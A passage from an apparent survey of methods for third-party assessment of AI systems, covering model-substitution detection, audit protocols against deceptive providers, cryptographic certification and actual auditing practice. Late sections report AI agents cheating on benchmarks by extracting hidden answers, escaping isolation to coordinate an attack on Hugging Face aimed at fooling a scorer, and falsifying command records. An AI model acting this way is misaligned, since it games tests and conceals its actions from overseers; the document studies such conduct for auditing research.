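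With 200 requests and 10% substitution, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 7% of the time. In the short-answer settings where the researchers compared the methods, adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test detected none of the main substitutes at 10% substitution. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer with ordinary user settings, API-TAIL's detection rate was 0% at 10% substitution and 7% at 25%. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it on closed models.

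Substitution may already have affected published research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and found their addresses in the code for 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed a check for the claimed model's characteristic patterns. On a medical exam, Gemini-2.5-flash was right 84% of the time through Google's own interface and about 37% through the unofficial ones. They caution that a failed check is evidence of substitution but does not prove it.

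Passing such a test also does not prove that the models are the same, because a substitute may differ only on prompts that nobody tried. The next section discusses cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer, which aim to solve this problem.

### Reassessing a system after it changes

A provider can also change its own model after an assessment. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints for more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. The paper concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive.

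That method needs output probabilities, but the one Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the first token of each answer. A language model gives every possible next token a score. If two scores differ by d, the higher-scoring token is e^(d/T) times as likely to appear as the other, where T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens are tied, so that each appears half the time, and an update raises one score by 0.05. At T = 1 the split becomes about 51 to 49, which is hard to notice. At T = 0.01 the odds become e⁵, or about 148 to 1, so the lower-scoring token almost never appears.

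To find prompts with such ties, the assessor sends random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce different first tokens. It can resend these prompts later to see whether the answers still vary. In controlled tests, the method cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only outputs. Chauvin and colleagues tried it on 131 commercial endpoints and found suitable prompts for most of them.

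Such an alarm does not show what changed, or whether the change matters for a particular task. Differential assessment, which Srivastava and Fainekos recommend, is meant to find this out without reassessing the whole system. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) applies it to the kind of readable model that query-based methods learn, which gives preconditions and effects for every instruction. The paper's example is a rover that could collect rock samples when its battery was at least half full. After an update it needs a full battery to do so, and mission planners who do not know this may plan work that it cannot complete.

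The algorithm starts with the old description and a short record of the updated system's behaviour. One of the two kinds of change it looks for is behaviour that the old description rules out, such as the rover collecting a sample without equipment it used to need. When the algorithm finds such behaviour, it marks the relevant entries in the description as possibly out of date. Each entry states whether a given fact matters as a precondition or effect of a given instruction.

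Lost abilities are harder to find, because a record of successful actions does not show what the system can no longer do. The algorithm looks for them by comparing plan lengths. Suppose the record shows that the rover, with a half-full battery, charged itself before it collected a sample. According to the old description, it could have collected the sample immediately. If the rover always takes the shortest route to its goal, the extra step means it has lost an ability. The algorithm finds the first instruction in the old plan that differs from what the rover did, here the instruction to collect a sample, and marks the entries for that instruction.

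It then investigates only the marked entries, using the same kind of queries as the 2021 algorithm of Verma and colleagues. In the example, it could tell the rover to collect a sample when its battery is half full and see that the rover cannot.

Nayyar and colleagues tested the algorithm on six standard planning problems. They compared it with the 2021 algorithm, which starts from scratch, and counted how many queries that algorithm needed to reach the same accuracy. These are the results for four of the problems when half of the entries had changed:

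| Problem | Entries | Queries from scratch | Queries with differential assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
| Termes | 134 | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

In the largest problem, differential assessment needed about a fifth as many queries as the older algorithm. But it may leave errors in its description, because it checks an entry only if something in the record conflicts with the old description. The older algorithm can continue until its description is completely correct. If the rover had a full battery at every step in the record, differential assessment would not test what happens when the battery is half full. The records in these experiments contained only ten steps. Even when more than half of the entries had changed, the final descriptions were at least 70% accurate in five of the six problems, though 70% may still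 be too low for a hospital.

Like the 2021 algorithm, the method requires fixed results and full observability, and the old vocabulary must still apply. To find lost abilities, the assessor must be able to make the system plan optimally, which is rarely possible with an agent built on a language model. Nayyar and colleagues do not say how much a system must change before it is better to start again. Until that is clearer, an assessor could use the method for most instructions but retest every entry for the few where an error would be dangerous, such as handling medication.

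## Assessing a system whose provider may mislead the assessor

A provider that knows how an assessor works can prepare for the assessment. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta runs an Ad Library, which regulators and researchers can search for fraudulent advertisements. The company tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were searching for, ran the same searches, and deleted the fraudulent ads it found. This gave the regulators a false impression of compliance and saved Meta the cost of verifying ads systematically.

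A definition has to specify which parts of the assessment a possibly misleading provider controls and which of the system's answers the provider can change, because what an assessor can conclude about the provider depends on both.

### Who has to control what

The simplest definition of a third party is any assessor other than the provider. Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* uses a narrower one, based on who hires the auditor. Internal auditors belong to the organisation they audit. External auditors are independent, but the organisation hires them. Third-party auditors are also independent, and the organisation does not hire them. A laboratory is therefore an external auditor if the robot's maker pays it, and a third party if the hospital pays instead.

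It is easy to check who pays, but this does not settle who controls the result. A more exact definition can divide an assessment into four jobs:

| Job | What a provider in control of it could do |
|---|---|
| Choosing the queries | Leave out emergency deliveries |
| Recording the responses | Delete the runs that failed |
| Scoring the responses | Count a drug left in the corridor as delivered |
| Reaching and publishing the verdict | Lower the pass mark after seeing the results, or withhold the report |

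An assessment is then third-party, with respect to a particular claim, if the provider controls none of the four.

A laboratory paid by the provider can still do all four jobs if the contract allows it. But Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A provider that controls publication could hire five laboratories and publish only the most favorable report, which has the same effect as running one test five times and submitting the best result. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent this, and mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. Payment can also affect how a laboratory uses the control it has, and this incentive problem needs separate safeguards.

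A laboratory can also work inside the provider's offices and remain a third party, as long as the provider cannot alter its records or use a nondisclosure agreement to block its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of the auditing team could work on site under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement when the information is sensitive. However, the provider may see every query as the laboratory types it. The laboratory still chooses the queries, but the provider can adapt to them, as Meta did.

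The provider's own test tools are a harder case, because one program often chooses the queries, records the responses and scores them. Suppose the robot maker's program repeats a failed delivery up to twice without reporting it, and records a success if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, a robot that succeeds in 60% of emergencies will score 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A laboratory that runs this program and signs the result controls only the verdict. The laboratory could use the program and still be a third party if it supplied its own orders, kept the raw recordings and scored them by its own rule. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's.

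### Answers that bind the provider

Even an assessor that does all four jobs learns only how the system answered its queries, and the provider can change the rest of the system's behaviour afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, define what the assessor can still conclude. They consider a company, such as a lender, whose rule h accepts or rejects each applicant. The assessor wants to know the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' approval rates:

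μ(h) = Pr(h approves | group 1) − Pr(h approves | group 0).

The assessor does not know the rule h, but it knows how applicants are distributed and a class H of rules that contains h. For example, H might contain every rule that adds up weighted facts about the applicant and compares the total with a threshold. After the assessor asks a set S of questions, the rules in H that agree with all the answers form the version space, H(h, S).

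After the assessment, the lender may switch to any rule in the version space. If it switched to a rule outside it, the assessor could repeat an old question and get a different answer. An estimate μ̂ is ε-manipulation-proof if

|μ(h′) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every h′ in H(h, S).

A manipulation-proof estimate can require far more questions than an ordinary one. In an example adapted from Yan and Zhang, a lender rejects everyone in group 0, and group 1 contains 1,000 equally common kinds of applicant, each of which the lender may accept or reject. The gap between the groups' acceptance rates is then the share of the 1,000 kinds that the lender accepts. By Hoeffding's inequality, 24 random questions are enough to estimate this share to within 0.25 with 90% confidence. But if the lender rejects all 24, it can later accept the other 976 without contradicting any answer. For a manipulation-proof estimate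 with the same margin, the assessor has to ask about at least 500 kinds. With a million kinds, the ordinary estimate would still take 24 questions, while the manipulation-proof one would take 500,000.

Knowing more about the rule can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose the assessor knows that the lender approves everyone in group 1 above some income, and there are 1,000 income levels. The assessor can find the cut-off with ten questions by repeated halving. No other cut-off fits the answers, so the lender cannot change its rule without contradicting one of them.

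Yan and Zhang give a general procedure for choosing the questions:

1. Keep track of all the rules that agree with the answers so far.
2. Find the largest and smallest gap among these rules. If they differ by at most 2ε, report the midpoint and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask the question that minimises the number of further questions needed in the worst case.
4. Discard the rules that disagree with the answer, and return to step 2.

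They prove that no deterministic procedure has a better worst case. For large classes, step 3 takes an infeasible amount of computation, and under standard assumptions so does even a rough approximation. Their practical alternative guesses a rule that fits the answers, then searches for two rules that match the guess on all the chosen questions but have very different gaps. It adds questions on which at least one of the two differs from the guess. When no such pair remains, it puts the questions to the lender. If every answer matches the guess, the estimate is manipulation-proof. Otherwise, the procedure starts again with a better guess.

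The guarantee depends on the lender knowing that the assessor may repeat a question. If the lender can tell the assessor from a customer, it can give the assessor the old answer and everyone else a new one. The assessor therefore has to repeat its questions through an ordinary customer's account.

### Why flexible models are harder to assess

The income cut-off was easy to locate because each answer revealed a lot about other applicants. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) examine the opposite extreme, a class of models that can produce any pattern of answers. They prove that, for such a class, no way of choosing questions does better than random sampling, even if the assessor uses earlier answers to choose each new question.

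An answer about one applicant gives the assessor no information about any other. Suppose each group has 100,000 possible applicants and the assessor asks about 1,000 from each. The lender can still decide freely about the other 99% of each group, so it can move either approval rate by up to 0.99. The possible gaps between the two approval rates therefore span a range of width 1.98, compared with a maximum of 2 (from −1 to 1). Asking about a different 1,000 applicants from each group would leave a range of the same width.

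Even if a lender could not use most of these rules and still make money, it could mislead the assessor with a flexible model, which can memorise its answers to the assessor and remain accurate elsewhere. Godinot and colleagues define a model's capacity as the largest number of examples it can fit while still performing well on new data, and show that the impossibility result extends to models of large capacity. In experiments on common models for tabular data, the room for manipulation was closely related to a standard measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels. They hope the work will persuade lawmakers to give regulators more than black-box access.

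This is a problem for assessments of taskable systems, which usually rely on large neural networks. It is consistent with the earlier result that black-box tests cannot rule out rare failures, since both results depend on untested inputs being unrelated to tested ones. However, a rare failure matters only if someone encounters it, whereas a provider that switches models can change the answers to nearly all inputs.

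### When the provider falsifies answers during the test

Yan and Zhang assume that the lender's answers come from a real rule in the known class. A less scrupulous lender could compute the true answers, alter a few of them before replying, and leave its deployed model alone. In their 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues calculate how few it has to alter. If the true gap is d, the lender passes when the measured gap is at most ε, and the smaller group has n_min members in the test, the lender must change at least

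(d − ε) · n_min

answers, rounded up. In a test with 200 applicants from each group, hiding an excess of 0.01 takes two changes.

Such changes are hard to see in the answers themselves. In the experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho described earlier, a detector with access only to outputs did no better than guessing. An assessor can do better if it already knows some of the answers, for instance because it submitted the same applications through the lender's public website. Godinot and colleagues call these known cases canaries. If the lender changes m of n answers, and each of k canaries looks like an ordinary question with probability q, the chance of catching at least one change is

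1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

For two changes in 400, with five canaries and q = 0.8, this is only 2%.

The protocol hides the test inside a larger set of questions. The assessor and the lender agree on, say, 2,000 applications. The lender answers all of them and sends a cryptographic fingerprint of its answers, so it cannot change them later. The assessor then fetches the answers to a random 400 using private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries from a database without revealing which ones. The lender does not know which answers to falsify, so it has to reduce the gap across all 2,000.

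According to their theorem, 220 changes are enough to hide the same excess of 0.01 with at least a 95% chance of passing, provided ε is large enough to allow that many. Five canaries would have about a 37% chance of catching this. But the theorem does not show that the lender needs so many changes. A lender that accepted roughly even odds of passing could change about ten answers, just enough to bring the gap across all 2,000 down to ε. That is the same share as two in 400, so the canaries would be no more likely to expose it. The protocol therefore helps most against a provider that needs a high chance of passing.

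Godinot and colleagues also applied their formulas to models trained on three public datasets, assuming the provider hides half of its gap. With 50 canaries, the calculated chance of detection rose from 20% to 36% for a gender gap in credit-card data, and from 68% to 90% for a racial gap in data on criminal defendants. It rose only from 1.5% to 2.8% for a language gap in hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of cases and the gap was tiny.

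Canaries are one form of prior knowledge. Godinot and colleagues report that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) studied a more general form, in which the assessor has some idea of the correct answers. If a lender claims that its credit decisions are accurate, an assessor might compare them with records of who repaid their loans, since a lender that alters decisions to close a gap will contradict some of those records. This detects manipulation only if the lender does not know exactly what the assessor knows, because otherwise it can falsify only the answers that the assessor cannot check.

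Another approach assumes a limit on how often the provider lies. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) lets the provider decide when to falsify its responses based on the assessor's current estimate, but assumes that it corrupts any given part of a response with probability below one half. The method learns comparisons between groups without reconstructing the whole model, and the number of additional queries it needs depends on how much the provider lies. The assumption is hard to justify for a provider willing to falsify every answer that matters.

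### Letting an untrusted provider do most of the testing

A provider usually has more computing power and staff than an assessor, so it would help if the provider could do most of the work without having to be trusted. Interactive proofs make this possible for some claims. In 2021 Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff applied them to machine learning as PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. The provider tries to convince the assessor that a model is nearly as accurate as the best model in some class. In one version, the assessor has only random labelled examples, while the provider can find out the label of any input. The assessor leaves most of the labelling to the provider, but chooses its questions so that it can check some of the answers against its own examples. Yan and Zhang note that verification takes fewer resources than learning a model for some classes and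 just as many for others.

PAC verification cannot confirm an honest claim about a mediocre model, because it asks whether a model is close to the best. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, instead verify claims of the form "the system fails on a share σ of inputs". Let μ be the true share. Their definition uses two margins, ε_c and a larger one, ε_f:

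- A protocol is complete if, whenever |μ − σ| ≤ ε_c and the provider follows the rules, the assessor accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- A protocol is sound if, whenever |μ − σ| > ε_f, the assessor accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the provider does.

Soundness has to hold even against a provider with unlimited computing power that knows the system's result on every input. Repeating the protocol can make both error probabilities as small as desired. If the truth lies between the two margins, either verdict is allowed. The difference g = ε_f − ε_c is the gap, and a smaller gap makes the task harder. (These are properties of a protocol, and have nothing to do with the sound and complete models that QACE learns.)

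Suppose the robot's maker claims that the robot fails 4% of simulated deliveries, and the parties set ε_c = 0.01 and ε_f = 0.03, so that g = 0.02. The assessor should accept if the true rate is between 3% and 5%, and reject if it is below 1% or above 7%. The simplest protocol in the paper has five steps:

1. The parties fix the robot's software, the distribution of orders and the judge.
2. The assessor draws m random orders and sends them to the provider.
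3. The provider runs all m deliveries and returns a score for each, 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.
4. The assessor rejects the claim if the average score differs from 0.04 by more than ε_c + g/2, or 0.02.
5. Otherwise, the assessor picks some of the orders at random, runs them itself, and rejects the claim if any score differs from the provider's.

Couteau and colleagues set the sample size m to 8 · ln(2/δ) / g², rounded up. For δ = 0.05 and g = 0.02, m is 73,778 deliveries. With a sample of this size, the observed failure rate is within g/4, or half a percentage point, of the true rate with 95% probability.

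Step 5 needs 598 spot checks to keep the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 10%. Suppose the robot really fails more than 7% of the time. Unless the sample is unusual, it contains more than 6.5% failures. To pass step 4, the provider must report at most 6%, so it must falsify more than 0.5% of the scores, which is at least 369 of them. Each random check finds a false score with probability above 0.005, so the chance that all 598 checks miss is below 5%. Adding the 5% chance of an unusual sample gives the 10% limit.

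An assessor working alone would need about 15,000 deliveries to achieve the same error limit. With the provider's help, the assessor runs only 598, although the two parties together run about five times as many as the assessor would alone. The provider must return all its scores before it learns which ones the assessor will check, or it could falsify the others without being caught. The simulator must also use the same random seed for the provider's run and the assessor's check. Otherwise, chance variation in the robot's results would make an honest provider look dishonest.

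### What the bounds of order 1/g and 1/g² mean

In general, for a gap of g, the assessor needs on the order of 1/g checks and the provider on the order of 1/g² tests. Couteau and colleagues prove that neither figure can be improved by more than a constant factor. The assessor's bound holds because a cheating provider can act as if the system were slightly better than it is by giving false scores on only about a fraction g of inputs. The assessor must check at least one of these inputs, which takes on the order of 1/g attempts. The provider's bound holds because the two parties together must distinguish two failure rates that differ by about g, which takes on the order of 1/g² tests even if both are honest.

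They also prove that an honest provider must sometimes fail the assessment by bad luck, because a protocol that always accepted true claims would require the parties together to test a fixed share of all possible inputs.

The bounds matter less for a claim that the system never fails. If σ and ε_c are both 0 and g = 0.02, the assessor can run 150 random tests without the provider's help and reject at the first failure. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a system that fails more than 2% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing, so the provider's help saves little testing.

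### Where the test data come from

Couteau and colleagues use the term "black-box sampling" for the data, not for the system. Each call returns a fresh random input, and nobody can choose or inspect the randomness that produced it. Collecting real orders from hospitals would be an example. In this setting the assessor runs the robot on only 598 orders but must still collect all 73,778 itself, because a provider that supplied them could pick easy ones. Couteau and colleagues prove that, for claimed rates well away from 0 and 1, the assessor must collect on the order of 1/g² inputs, however it interacts with the provider.

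In what they call gray-box sampling, both parties can run the same data generator and choose its random seed. The assessor can then send a short seed that determines the whole sample and generate only the inputs it wants to check. The system itself can remain a black box in both settings.

A generator also lets several assessors share the provider's work. The parties first fix the system, the generator and the judges, and agree to derive the seeds from a future public event such as a lottery draw. Because nobody can yet predict the inputs, the provider cannot tailor the system to them. After the draw, the provider runs the system once on the resulting sample, and any assessor can spot-check the scores. Covering ten criteria at once requires 119,830 inputs, compared with 73,778 for one criterion, with g = 0.02 and a 5% chance that any average in the sample is misleading.

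The result then applies to generated inputs, which may differ from real ones. If the two distributions differ by at most 1% in total, the overall failure rate differs by at most 1 percentage point. But if emergencies make up 5% of orders and all the difference is among them, their failure rate can be off by 20 percentage points. Couteau and colleagues leave it to others to show that a generator is realistic.

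### Judges who disagree

Rejecting a claim at the first mismatch is reasonable when a program does the scoring, but too strict when people do. If the two parties' judges honestly disagree about 1% of deliveries, an honest provider has a 99.8% chance of being rejected over 598 checks.

Couteau and colleagues therefore give another protocol for this case. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges may differ by any amount on a share ρ of the inputs, and by at most γ on the rest. Their average disagreement is then at most κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ. The claim concerns the average of the provider's scores, but the assessor can check it only with its own judge, whose average may be up to κ higher or lower. This reduces the usable gap from g to

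η = g − 2κ.

With g = 0.02, the guarantee disappears once κ reaches 0.01. For pass-or-fail scores, this means the judges must agree on more than 99% of deliveries.

In this protocol, the provider first reports the total number of failures in the sample. For each check, the provider divides this total between the two halves of the sample, and the assessor picks a half at random. They repeat this with the chosen half until one delivery remains, and the assessor compares the provider's score for that delivery with its own. The assessor accepts if at most a fraction g/2 of the checks end in a mismatch. If the reported total is false, the provider must give a false score to at least one delivery, so the checks produce more mismatches than honest disagreement would.

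This tolerance requires many scores. For g = 0.02, κ = 0.005 and an error limit of 10%, the formulas require about 1.5 million scores from the provider and 23,000 from the assessor. The assessor could estimate the failure rate, as judged by its own judge, from about 15,000 scores, so at this gap it would do better to test alone unless the claim has to be about the provider's judgements. The protocol also takes κ as given, so someone has to measure how often the judges disagree. They may well disagree more than 1% of the time on a question such as whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

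### Proving which model gave an answer

Spot checks catch false scores, but they do not show that customers will get the system the assessor queried. If the provider runs a special version on its own servers for the assessment, its reported scores and the assessor's checks will agree. Couteau and colleagues assume that the model is fixed before the assessment, and regard relaxing this assumption as one of the most important directions for further work.

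Cryptography can enforce the assumption without revealing the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, explain how with the example of an insurance company that uses a confidential model to approve or deny claims. The method uses two tools. A commitment is a short string computed from the model and a random number. It reveals nothing about the model, and the company cannot feasibly find a different model that matches it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A typical certification then has four steps:

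1. The assessor sends the company a set of test cases.
2. The company publishes a commitment to its model and proves in zero knowledge that the committed model is, for example, at least 95% accurate on those cases.
3. The assessor certifies the commitment.
4. With each later decision, the company sends the customer a proof that the committed model made it.

The last step prevents the company from switching models, whereas statistical tests of an interface can only make a switch more likely to be detected. Godinot and colleagues caution that such proofs may require a lot of computation and that the provider has to cooperate in producing them.

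Luck and colleagues found a serious flaw in the order of the first two steps. The company sees the test cases before it commits to a model, so it can prepare a model for those cases. Some schemes also require proof that the company trained the model honestly on a committed dataset, but the company can forge the training data. In one experiment, a model certified as more than 99% accurate on the test cases was less than 30% accurate on fresh cases from the same distribution. Simple statistical comparisons of the training data with the test data did not reveal the forgery.

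In these attacks, the cryptography worked as intended, and the proof correctly showed that the committed model was accurate on the test cases. But a customer cares about other cases, and can learn almost nothing about the model in use from a mathematically valid certificate. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found that three were vulnerable, three were vulnerable if the assessor used public test data, and three were resistant.

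Their remedy is to make the test data independent of the model and its training data. The company commits to a model before the assessor draws fresh cases. A few hundred cases are then enough to estimate the model's accuracy well, but no number is enough if the company knew the cases beforehand. The assessor also needs a continuing supply of new cases, because it can't safely reuse any that the company saw during an earlier assessment.

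A commitment also removes the difficulty Yan and Zhang identified. A lender bound to one model cannot switch to another that gives the assessor the same answers, so in their example 24 random questions are enough again, even if the model can fit anything.

These proofs cover only what a computer can calculate from the committed data. They can show that a particular model chose the robot's route, but the hospital still needs a reliable sensor or witness to confirm that the drug reached the patient. A commitment also does not remove a trigger that the provider built in beforehand, such as the signature check of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. If someone activates that trigger with a valid signature, the proof will still correctly confirm that the certified model gave the answer.

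## How auditing practice compares with the definitions

The protocols in the last section assume that the parties have already fixed the system, the tasks and the judge. In practice, outside assessors of AI often leave some of these open or examine things the definitions do not cover.

Five documents from 2025 and 2026 show the range of auditing practice. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of audits for companies whose AI is at most a year behind the best. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from Carnegie Mellon University and two trials of it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what the Forum's member companies do. The other two are reports by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. One covers METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026).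 The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concerns an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

| Part | Brundage and colleagues, lowest level | Kim and colleagues, trials | METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | METR, Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | One AI system, in several versions and settings | A document tagger and a housing tool, with the teams behind them | The final model, and a version without guardrails | Agents running several models, in one past incident |
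| Task family | A type of risk, such as cyberattacks; otherwise unstated | None | A suite of software tasks | None; events from 26 June to 13 July 2026 |
| Judge | Unstated | The assessor, using a table of four grades | The suite's scoring, plus METR's treatment of cheating | Three researchers, helped by AI agents |
| Quantity | Whether the system can "reliably" do something; pass mark unstated | Quality of the process and its outcomes | Length of task the model can complete | Answers to seven questions |
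| Protocol | Private tests and some attacks over a few weeks; number unstated | Interviews with 4 and 7 people | Run the suite and look for cheating | Study about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Error | Unstated | Unstated | Depends heavily on the treatment of cheating | Estimates of how complete the records are |

The Frontier Model Forum's report has no column because it leaves every part to the individual assessment. It classifies assessments by purpose. To confirm a provider's results, an outsider repeats the provider's tests or reviews its methods and reasoning. To check how robust the conclusions are, the outsider uses its own methods, which may include attacks on the safeguards. Outside experts may also add skills or staff to the provider's own testing. The Forum acknowledges that evaluations of frontier capabilities lack technical standards, which makes results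 hard to compare.

The Forum suggests repeating tests whose results fall close to a threshold. Suppose a provider must add safeguards once a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, and the provider reports 48. If the model has an even chance of solving each task, the standard error of one run is 5 tasks, so a second run could easily give 52 even if nobody made a mistake. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how large a difference counts as a contradiction.

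METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is much more specific, but the model's cheating caused problems for the judge. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same kind of software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

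Suppose a model honestly solves 60 of 100 tasks, cheats on 20 and fails the other 20. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 75% if the assessor discards the tasks it cheated on. Running more tasks would not settle which figure to report. METR believes that the prompts in its test software can affect how often a model cheats, so a full description of the system has to include them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

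Kim and colleagues assess how well an organisation builds and runs a system. In their framework, an assessor interviews people in six roles, from leaders to affected communities, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor grades each stage of the project from "lagging" to "industry-leading" and gives the whole system one of four overall grades, including one for when the assessor had inadequate access. In the trials, Kim and colleagues interviewed four people about a document tagger that a private firm had already abandoned, and seven about a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. They collected no data, performance records or documentation and report no overall grade, though "inadequate access" might have been the right one. One of the six experts they consulted found the framework less applicable to general-purpose AI.

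### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs, reasoning and output probabilities of several versions; some internal information | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
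| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, logs and decision records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All weights and training data; authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

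They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might become so in 2027 with enough investment.

The levels differ mainly in what they assume about the provider. At level 1, auditors trust most of the provider's statements. At level 2, they can detect carelessness and selective reporting but assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Level 4 is meant to work even if the provider is well-resourced and takes every opportunity to cheat. Specifying these assumptions is close to the formal requirement that a definition list what the provider can do.

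However, the levels do not specify a margin of error. In Brundage and colleagues' example of a level 1 conclusion, an auditor reports finding no evidence over three weeks that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A reader can't tell whether the auditor made 50 attempts or 5,000, or what success rate would have counted as reliable. A level 2 auditor would also repeat a sample of the provider's own tests and check statistically that the audited model is the one customers use. These checks justify more trust in the results but do not make them more precise.

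Most assessments have not reached even level 1. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access as ordinary users. They also found that evaluators typically examined a system once and worked under confidential contracts. Some companies did not name their evaluators. OpenAI named evaluators in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, which included sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

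### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

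Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate significantly?
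7. Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded questions about whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were effective.

The formal definitions assume that an assessor can query the system, but these researchers could not, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the attack. They had to rely on records that OpenAI supplied and could not test how often the model would behave the same way.

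The way OpenAI selected the records strongly affected what the researchers could learn. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Because this search favored attackers, the sample could not show what share of the agents attacked. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. The researchers say the return visits substantially deepened their understanding, and they revised the report significantly.

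To find out how complete the new records were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This method is much like a formal estimate because it has a defined population and a random sample. An assessor needs to trace at least 99 of the 100 messages to be 95% confident that the true share exceeds 95%.

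Judging what the agents had done was harder. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as often unreliable. Sol was also one of the models under investigation and had produced 122 of the transcripts. Some of the attacking agents had learned to falsify the record of which commands they ran. An automated search found 96 instances of this, or about 7% of the transcripts, but missed several that the researchers already knew about. If it found only 80% of them, the true share would be about 9%. The definitions in the last section cover a provider that tampers with the records, but not a system that does so itself.

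METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report on the attack, although METR could always describe the scope and terms of the investigation. METR states that it disclosed in the report any redactions important to its conclusions. Neither assessment was fully third-party under the strict definition in the last section, which requires that the provider control no part of the assessment.

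A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and said investigators should have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said that researchers doing a fuller investigation would need to be able to run all the models involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff, which could take weeks or months.

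### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers models that pose systemic risks. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test such a model. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The code calls for scientific rigour but does not prescribe the tasks, the judge or the margin of error.

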